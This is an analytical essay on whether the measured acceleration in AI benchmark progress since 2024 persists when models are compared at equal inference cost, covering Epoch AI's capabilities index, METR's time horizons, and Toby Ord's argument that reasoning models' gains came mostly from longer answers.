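# Does the measured speed-up in AI progress hold when scores are compared at equal inference cost?

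## The speed-up since 2024 and what reasoning models changed

Researchers measure AI progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks whose answers a program can check. On several measures built from benchmarks, the best systems have improved faster since 2024 than before. The change came at about the same time as reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Writing the chain of thought takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, and the user pays for it. The faster improvement may therefore come partly from better models and partly from spending more money on each answer.

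Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in the argument. GPQA Diamond contains 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which experts wrote to be hard even for non-experts who can search the web. AIME-style tests follow the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. FrontierMath contains a few hundred original problems by professional mathematicians, the hardest at research level. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that the project's tests pass.

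### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark cannot show a trend for long. As Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, points out, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Early models get almost everything wrong, later ones get almost everything right, and from then on the scores barely separate one model from the next. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by stitching nearly forty benchmarks into one scale. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use when different pupils sit different papers. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, the slope being how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The predicted score is

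σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the benchmark's difficulty, a its slope, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score one half. A computer then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the scores on record. Two models that never sat the same test still land on the same scale, as long as other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary: Epoch pins Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

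To check whether progress had changed pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It fitted two straight lines joined at a hinge, and of the 5,000 hinge dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Because 17 models is a small sample, Epoch also repeated the fit on thousands of random resamples of the data. The speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold (a 90% interval), so it is fairly certain that progress sped up, but the date is uncertain, with estimates ranging from March 2023 to August 2024.

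The April 2024 date is probably still compatible with crediting reasoning models for the speed-up, even though its whole range falls before the release of o1-preview. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already about 4.7 points above the other, equal to some nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. A fit whose two lines must meet at the breakpoint can't show a jump like that. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. A jump in September would therefore appear in such a fit as an earlier bend, roughly where the April estimate puts it.

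The comparison is limited because Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models covers only 2023 to early 2025. These data can't show how fast non-reasoning models would have improved if developers had kept building them at the frontier.

When Epoch ran that analysis, the record belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5 points. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

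### METR's time horizon

The other much-cited index comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and is measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

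A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. On tasks it completes, the model is usually several times faster than a person. Its success rate is about 50% across tasks of that length, but varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

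The measure became famous for its steady exponential growth. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised version with 228 tasks instead of 170. Over the whole period from 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. Counting only models from 2023 on, it doubled every 131 days. Counting only those from 2024 on, it doubled every 89 days, or grew about seventeenfold a year. The record rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Epoch AI applied its hinge method to METR's earlier data and found a bend in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster.

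These figures depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and had to estimate the others. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks remain that the models fail. A correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier ones by less. The doubling time, which matters more for a question about acceleration, has held up better than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically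 wrong by as much as people differ from one another.

By May 2026 METR was warning that measured time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, from an account in The Information, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a little slower than the 89-day rate but still nearly twice as fast as the long-run rate.

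### Four metrics and eight curves

A bend in one index could result from how the index was built. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful check so far. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks including FrontierMath and a mock AIME, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest was a straight line. The others included a line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

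Flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch compared curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's error on the next six months of results, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated. Epoch's broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, one of which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

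Three of the four metrics, all except WeirdML, showed strong evidence of a speed-up over a single line from 2023 onward. Across those three, two separate lines predicted best, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterward. Several upward-bending curves also did well on particular metrics, so the test can't distinguish a new steady rate from continuing acceleration. Spending more on each answer could easily explain a single jump, but to explain a steeper slope, spending would have to keep growing every year, or each dollar would have to buy more than it used to.

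All three metrics rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can mark the answer. Epoch cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November update gives this some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

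There may also have been a second speed-up, with a different cause. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access to the company examined how much AI now speeds up AI research there. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3), and most of the increase probably comes from AI doing the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public scores only partly fit the finding. In Epoch's September data, Anthropic's best score rose 12.5 points between November 2025 and June 2026, or about 23 a year. But the overall record rose only 9.4 points over nearly the same months,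 so some of Anthropic's rise was catching up with its rivals.

### How a longer answer becomes a larger bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Developers charge by the token, with one price for input (what the user sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Both are four times the median for comparable models, which is $2 for input and $10 for output according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

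Reasoning models produce more output than earlier language models. A developer first pre-trains a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Models trained this way on mathematics and code write long chains of thought, in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Users often can't see this text but still pay for it, because providers bill hidden reasoning tokens at the output rate, according to *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to choose between models. In that study, the small model GPT-5 nano averaged 272 output tokens per query, 206 of them hidden. The share is larger on harder work. Across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens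 made up a median of 94.7% of the cost.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of thinking on answer length by testing the same small open model, Qwen-4B, with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised the model's average answer length from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens and the share of test questions it got right from 53.0% to 77.1%.

Those two lengths show why the listed price can mislead. Suppose a question is 500 tokens long. One model charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and answers in 1,943 tokens. The question costs $0.001 and the answer $0.0194, about 2.0 cents in total. A second model charges half as much for both but reasons first and writes 8,728 tokens. The question costs $0.0005 and the answer $0.0436, for a total of about 4.4 cents, more than twice the first model's total despite the lower price per token.

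Real cost gaps can be far wider than this. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models made far fewer errors on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, an older set of competition problems, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per query.

The cost of running a single model can now vary too, because most reasoning models have an effort setting, with levels such as low, high and "max", that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats each setting as a separate product because the bill can change while the model and its listed price stay the same. The last few increases in effort can improve accuracy very little. *The Reasoning Tax* found that higher effort often added thinking tokens for only small gains.

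### What the indices leave out

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's index adjusts for inference cost. The ECI now uses each model's best result across all its settings, according to the news site Aigazine. Earlier versions of Epoch's table listed the settings by name, with entries such as GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort near the top. METR caps the tokens and time in each run, but its staff then check that the model had enough tokens, so the cap is meant to stop runaway attempts rather than to keep spending equal between old and new models. Both indices therefore track the best score any model has reached by a given date, regardless of what it cost to run.

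The model that currently leads Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence is also the most expensive of the 73 models the firm ranks by cost. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, scores 65 points against a median of 40 and costs $26.54 per task. It wrote 275 million output tokens over the whole test, while the median model wrote 72.8 million.

It is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores comes from higher inference spending, because developers changed several things within the same few months, as Epoch's April report acknowledges. They put more reinforcement learning into training, their models began to produce reasoning tokens, and they used more computation on each answer. The additional reinforcement learning could make a model better at any given length of answer, while the additional computation per answer raises the inference cost. Even the Qwen comparison only partly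 separates these effects, because switching off the thinking shortens the answer but keeps whatever the model's weights had already gained from training.

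## Four ways to hold cost fixed, and what it means for acceleration to survive

Comparing models at the same cost helps separate improvements in the models from increases in spending, but cost can be measured in several ways. In a July post on how to measure agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools), METR (2026) describes each model by a curve that gives its score at every level of spending. A published benchmark score is usually one point on that curve, and the points for two models may be at very different levels of spending. A fair comparison either fixes the spending and compares scores, or fixes the score and compares spending. Researchers who fix the spending measure it in tokens, in dollars, or as a share of what a person would earn for the same task. Including the fixed-score method, there are four ways to compare models, and they can give different results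 for the same pair.

### What each comparison removes and what it leaves in

Comparing models at equal tokens removes the effect of longer answers. The comparison doesn't use prices, so cheaper chips and thinner profit margins don't affect it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 through the same software. Every model had the same token budget on a given benchmark, between 5 and 30 million per attempt depending on the benchmark, counting input, output and reasoning.

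Comparing models at equal token counts doesn't control for model size. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can score higher with the same number of tokens while costing several times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. To reach about 27%, o4-mini needed roughly 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The token count fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive.

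A dollar budget accounts for model size, to the extent that prices reflect it, but the comparison is then also affected by everything else that changes prices. In July 2026, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by about 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). One cent had bought about 1,700 output tokens and now bought about 8,300. In a comparison at equal dollars, Luna would have improved a great deal overnight even if its weights had not changed. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving, but in a passage that the developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company credits one set of software improvements with lowering serving costs by 20%. Other efficiencies and a smaller profit margin may each explain some of the remaining gap.

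Token caps and dollar caps don't adjust for the size of the task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that each time the human time for a task doubled, the fewest tokens in which any agent solved it rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 2. Under a fixed cap, agents therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. In one AISI test, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished on a budget below 30 million tokens.

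Letting the budget grow with the task avoids this problem. If a person earns $100 an hour and the cap is 10% of human cost, the model can spend $10 on a one-hour task and $80 on an eight-hour one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for this comparison. It reserves "inference scaling" for increases in a task's inference cost relative to what a person would be paid to do it. A model can go from 3% of human cost to 100% only once before it stops being worth using, but it can keep taking on larger tasks at 3%. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, expresses the same comparison as an hourly rate. If the length of tasks models can manage triples each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly rate stays the same and models remain equally competitive with people.

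In comparisons with human cost, every price cut still counts as progress, whatever its cause, and so would a rise in wages. These comparisons also need good estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. METR has had to guess many of these times for its longest tasks, and most question-and-answer benchmarks don't have them.

The fourth comparison fixes a score and follows the lowest price at which any model reaches it. That price can fall because smaller models match older large ones, because models reason more briefly, because hardware improves or because sellers compete harder. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, try to separate these causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They therefore measure how fast prices fall among only open-weight models, divide out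 a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, and attribute the rest, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. They attribute the faster fall among closed models to competition.

Some price estimates ignore answer length. An older one from Epoch AI used the price per million tokens and found that the price of a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

The price of a fixed score also does not capture new records, because a score that no model could reach before has no earlier price. This is a serious gap if most progress consists of doing new things. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones had not solved even on large budgets, and by solving them more reliably. Token savings were smaller and less consistent.

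### Improving, lagging and speeding up

People cite fixed-cost comparisons to support three different claims: that models within a given budget are improving at all, that they are improving more slowly than the record-setting models, and that their improvement has sped up. Only the third concerns acceleration. Suppose record scores rose by 8 points a year before 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards, while the best score within a budget of ten cents per task rose by 4 points a year and then by 7.5. Models within that budget would have improved throughout and fallen further behind the record every year, but their improvement would have sped up by the same factor as the record's.

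A wide gap between the best models and the affordable ones doesn't show whether the speed-up came from higher inference spending. Steady improvement at a fixed price doesn't show this either, because affordable models could have gained 8 points a year both before and after Epoch's estimated bend. Testing for acceleration requires fixed-cost data from both periods, which are scarce. For instance, the regressions by Gundlach and colleagues use prices from April 2024 onwards, so they include almost no data from before the bend.

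### The break-even formula

The arithmetic starts from the assumption that a model's score depends on its date and on the logarithm of what it costs to run. The logarithm is there because equal gains tend to need equal multiples of spending. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out, OpenAI's chart of o1's results looks like steady progress only because each step along the cost axis multiplies the computation. The score is then

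S = a + f·t + b·log₁₀(C)

where t is the date in years, C is the cost and a is a constant. The fixed-cost trend, f, is the number of points gained per year when cost stays the same. The number of points gained by spending ten times as much on the same date is b, which has nothing to do with the b in the ECI formula.

Now let g be the yearly growth in the cost of record-setting models, in powers of ten. If that cost rises tenfold a year, g is 1, and if it triples, g is about 0.5. Each year the record gains f points at constant cost and a further b × g points from higher spending. The peak trend is therefore f + b × g, and rearranging gives

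fixed-cost trend = peak trend − b × g

Writing this down once for the years before the bend and once for the years after it, and subtracting, gives the quantity that matters for acceleration:

change in fixed-cost trend = change in peak trend − b × (change in g)

The speed-up disappears only if b times the rise in g equals the rise in the peak slope. If costs grew quickly but at the same rate before and after the bend, g did not rise and the whole speed-up survives.

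For an invented example, take peak slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, which are close to what Epoch found for the ECI. Suppose the cost of record-setting models was flat before the bend and grew tenfold a year after it, so that g rose by 1. The outcome depends on b:

| Points per tenfold increase in cost (b) | Fixed-cost trend before | Fixed-cost trend after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | Progress sped up by 4 points a year |
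| 7 | 8 | 8 | No speed-up |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | Progress slowed down |

The starting value of g changes the fixed-cost trends but not whether the acceleration survives. If g went from 0.5 to 1.5 and b was 7, the fixed-cost trend would be 4.5 in both periods.

Whether the speed-up survives depends on how we count cost, because g can differ between the measures. Suppose record-setting models begin to use ten times as many tokens per task each year while the price per token halves. Then g is 1 in tokens but only 0.7 in dollars. If the tasks also become five times as long each year, the cost of human labor rises as fast as the dollar cost of running the model, so g is zero when cost is measured as a share of human cost. With b at 7, and no growth in any of these measures before the bend, the speed-up disappears at equal tokens, shrinks to about 2 points a year at equal dollars and is unchanged at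 an equal share of human cost.

The formula also links the fixed-cost trend to the price of a fixed score. If scores rise by f points a year at constant cost, and a tenfold saving costs b points, the price of a given score falls by f/b powers of ten a year. In the example, prices fall about 14-fold a year if b is 7, and 10,000-fold a year after the bend if b is 3. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the actual fall is 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Anyone who defends the speed-up by arguing that b is small therefore has to explain why prices haven't fallen much faster. The straight-line assumption may break down.

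### Why a jump is easier to buy than a slope

A one-off increase in spending raises the trend line without changing its slope. With b at 7, spending ten times as much on every answer lifts scores by 7 points, and if spending then stays at that level, scores keep rising at the old rate. Keeping the slope at 15 points a year instead of 8 requires spending to grow tenfold every year, so an answer that cost 10 cents at the start would cost $100 three years later.

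Epoch AI's best-fitting description of recent progress has both a jump and a steeper slope, but a few years of data may not be enough to show whether the steeper slope will last. If developers raise spending in stages over two years and then stop, the slope is steeper for those two years and falls back afterwards. Anyone who extrapolated from the trend partway through those two years would overestimate later progress.

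### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula treats b as one number, but it varies widely between benchmarks. Dividing the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured by the increase in tokens gives about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase on FrontierMath (from only 12 problems, so very uncertain) and about 0.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The value of b also depends on the rules of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, b was about 8 when models learned after each attempt whether they were right, and about 4 when they didn't.

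The slope b also varies along a single curve. According to Forethought, scores rise in a roughly straight line against log cost between about 20% and 80%, and flatten out at both ends. Once a model is on the flat part, spending more barely raises its score. An analyst who applies the mid-range b to such models will subtract too much and overstate how much of the progress came from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues deal with part of this by converting scores to log-odds, which straightens an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100%, but this doesn't help when a model levels off at 40%.

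The formula also assumes that a tenfold increase in spending adds as many points for a new model as for an old one. AISI's cybersecurity tests contradict this. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper when each model could use 50 million tokens per task than when it could use 2.5 million. If b rises with date in this way, there is no single fixed-cost trend, and progress looks faster with a large budget than with a small one. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found no such pattern on several public benchmarks. Scores at equal tokens rose from one half-year to the next, but the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend. The tasks may explain the difference, since AISI's can take a person many hours and most of the public benchmarks consist of exam-style questions.

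## The case that most of the gain was bought with longer answers

Toby Ord thinks a reasoning model would lose most of its gain in score over its predecessor if its answers were just as short. He published two essays about this in October 2025. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* divides one model's improvement into a part that came from training and a part that came from longer answers. *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) is too inefficient to replace longer answers as a source of progress.

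### A cost that returns with every answer

The division matters to Ord because developers pay for training once, however many people use the model, but pay for computation every time someone asks it a question. In the LessWrong discussion of *How well does RL scale*, he points out that this second cost grows with time, the number of users and how much each of them uses the model. A company can't recover it by selling to more people, as it can with training costs.

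For the first reasoning models, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training, while most of the headline results needed about thirty times as much computation per answer. If a company spends $1 billion on training a model and $1 billion a year on serving it, the extra training would cost $10 million, while answering the same questions at thirty times the length would cost an extra $29 billion a year.

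Ord doesn't expect most consumers to pay for that. Many pay about a dollar a day for a subscription, and he thinks the limit for most people in the near future is around ten dollars a day. Once prices reach that limit, answers can lengthen only as fast as the cost of a token falls, which he takes to be about threefold a year. Some businesses might pay 100 times as much, perhaps for coding, though he is sceptical of that too.

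Ord had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's o3 in his January 2025 essay for Forethought. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, had risen from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 in about three months. The version of o3 that scored 88% cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. That version used more than 1,000 times as much inference computation as the cheapest setting of o1, and OpenAI had also tuned it for the benchmark. Ord thought o3 was probably still better than o1 at equal cost, but nobody had published results for the two at the same cost.

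### Splitting the gain of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

To separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers, Ord needed a reasoning model and the model it was built from. He chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had already run both on several benchmarks and counted the tokens they wrote. It had run Claude 3.7 Sonnet once with thinking switched off and then with different limits on thinking.

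Ord plotted each score against the logarithm of its token count. The results for 3.7 Sonnet fell close to a straight line, so each doubling of length added about the same number of points. He extended the line back to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers and measured how far below the line the older model scored. He credited this gap to training, because it is what the newer model would gain without writing longer answers. He credited the rest of the rise, from that point on the line up to the best score, to length.

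On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set, the gap was 6 percentage points. Chains of thought up to thirty times as long added another 28 points.

| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from length | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The mock AIME figure probably overstates the role of length, because scores flatten out near zero and a straight line therefore underestimates the gain from training. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from training was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

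If cost is counted in tokens, b in the break-even formula (the gain from a tenfold increase in cost) would be about 19 percentage points on MATH level 5 and 30 on mock AIME. Both are well above the 12 points that McFadyen and colleagues' tests imply for FrontierMath. Long reasoning helps unusually much on MATH level 5 and mock AIME, so the share of the gain that comes from longer answers may be quite different on other tests.

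### Why Epoch AI's estimate was about half

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had studied the same two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and credited about half of the gain to each source. They measured the gain in training computation instead of percentage points. They fitted an S-curve relating a model family's scores to its pre-training computation, used it to estimate how much pre-training the older model would have needed to match the newer one's score, and divided that by how much it had actually received. For 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was around tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. To split it, they compared the gain with thinking on to the gain with thinking off. The two parts multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is roughly threefold from each.

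Much of Ord's disagreement with Ho and Berg comes from how they treated 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off. Even in that mode, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg credited all of its improvement in that mode to training, although they noted that the extra length made this uncertain. Ord credited to training only the improvement that would remain if its answers were as short as 3.5 Sonnet's.

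Ord's own lines show how much this choice matters. On MATH level 5, doubling or tripling answer length adds about 6 to 9 points. Crediting those points to training instead of length raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%. On mock AIME the share rises from 8% to about 27–37%, and on GPQA Diamond it reaches half or more. This removes most of the difference between the two estimates, and the change of unit may account for the rest. Ord's way of counting is right for a comparison at equal tokens, since users pay for visible and hidden tokens alike.

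### One pair of models and an assumed base

Both estimates of the split rely on one pair of models from one company, and Ord names other companies' models as the obvious next test. In a February 2026 comment on Ord's essay, a reader called Peter objected that such a comparison can't separate changes to the base model from changes in later training or in the test settings. The choice of benchmarks also limits the result. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did barely better than others on a creative-writing test and on GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photo was taken, so there is little gain to divide on those tests.

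It is also uncertain whether Anthropic built 3.7 Sonnet on 3.5 Sonnet. The company described 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't confirm it. Ord replies that his conclusion would be stronger if the assumption were wrong. If Anthropic had improved the base model in other ways, those improvements would explain part of the small gap he attributed to reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning would have contributed even less. This argument holds for the gap but not for the slope of the line, because a better base model might also make better use of a long chain of thought.

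I think the most serious difficulty is that training and length don't simply add up.

Ord himself says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long chains of thought productively. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that an older model given far more tokens would still fall short of a newer one, because the older model's scores level off sooner. Ord agreed that training enables longer reasoning, but replied that someone still has to pay for that reasoning every time the model is used.

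Ord is right about the inference cost, but how much of the gain came from training depends on the answer length at which the models are compared. At 3.5 Sonnet's usual length, training added 6 points on MATH level 5. At thirty times that length, training could account for most of the 34 points, if the older model would have gained little from the extra tokens. Ord's charts have only one data point for the older model, so they don't show how much it would have gained.

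The Sonnet comparison also covers only one step, from a model without reasoning to a model with it. It could explain the jump that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived, but not the steeper slope afterwards. Studying that slope would require comparing successive generations of reasoning models. Ord calls this comparison even more important, but outsiders mostly lack the data to make it.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

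Ord's second essay comes closer to addressing the question of slope. The revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, starts from two charts of o1's AIME score that OpenAI published with the model in September 2024. One plots the score against the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computation spent on each answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100.

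Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in computation per answer. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

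Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 covers the training of both o1 and o3, and the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of training. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which is consistent with the rule (the square root of 10 is about 3). GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 check is weaker because Ord has no figure for its training and notes only that another tenfold increase would fit.

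Poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning used little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Raising reinforcement learning from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds less than a tenth to the total. But a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

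Ord concluded that developers had perhaps another jump or two left before the easy gains ran out, and that longer answers would then be the main way left to turn computation into higher scores. He wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that he expected a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027. Record scores are a poor test of this forecast because, as he noted, METR's time horizons could keep rising partly because of higher inference spending.

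The threefold savings in tokens matter more for the question of acceleration than Ord's essay suggests. Where scores rise 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, as on mock AIME, needing a third as many tokens is equivalent to scoring about 14 points more at the same length. In the Sonnet comparison, the gain attributed to training was only 4 points. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, so savings of this size were coming quickly. Other improvements surely contributed to them, and Ord warns that comparing released models exaggerates the effect of reinforcement learning. But a fixed-cost trend includes improvements from every source, so models could still have improved fast at equal tokens even if reinforcement learning was as inefficient as he says.

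### How much weight the o1 charts can bear

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but he distrusts the 10,000-fold figure because the o1 charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes and Ord read the slopes off a small number of points. Ord's revised paper addresses the first objection by reproducing a version of the charts with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold span, but the second objection still stands.

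Denain also expects that developers have learned to train more efficiently since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks. He cites the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes for reinforcement learning, mostly on a small model with 8 billion parameters. They describe the score R after an amount of training computation C by an S-curve:

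R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half the gain, and B is the steepness. Recipes differed in both ceiling and steepness. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

According to Denain, the best training recipe in these runs improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, a widely used method. Doubling the slope would erase Ord's gap, because 100 times more training would then raise scores as much as 100 times more inference. Denain concedes that the runs were far smaller than OpenAI's. The curves also level off, which counts against expecting reinforcement learning to keep producing gains indefinitely.

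A possible cause of the shallow slope came up in the LessWrong discussion. While DeepSeek trained R1, the model's answers lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, so each round of training took more computation than the last. If answers lengthen this way, 100 times the computation allows only about ten times as many rounds, which could by itself halve the slope. Ord wasn't sure the calculation was right. If it is, developers could get more improvement from the same computation by keeping answers short during training, as a commenter named Jacob suggested.

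Longer extrapolations are even less certain. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line against the logarithm of training computation fitted past results very well. However, the line predicted reliably only up to about twice the computation already used, and it was less reliable on coding and planning.

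### When long reasoning becomes training data

A gain that comes from longer answers can become cheaper over time. Developers can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them, as Peter pointed out in the comments. If the next model then reaches the same answers in fewer tokens, the developer pays for the long reasoning once, rather than on every query. Denain describes a similar method, in which developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. He adds that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 reason much more briefly than 3.7 Sonnet.

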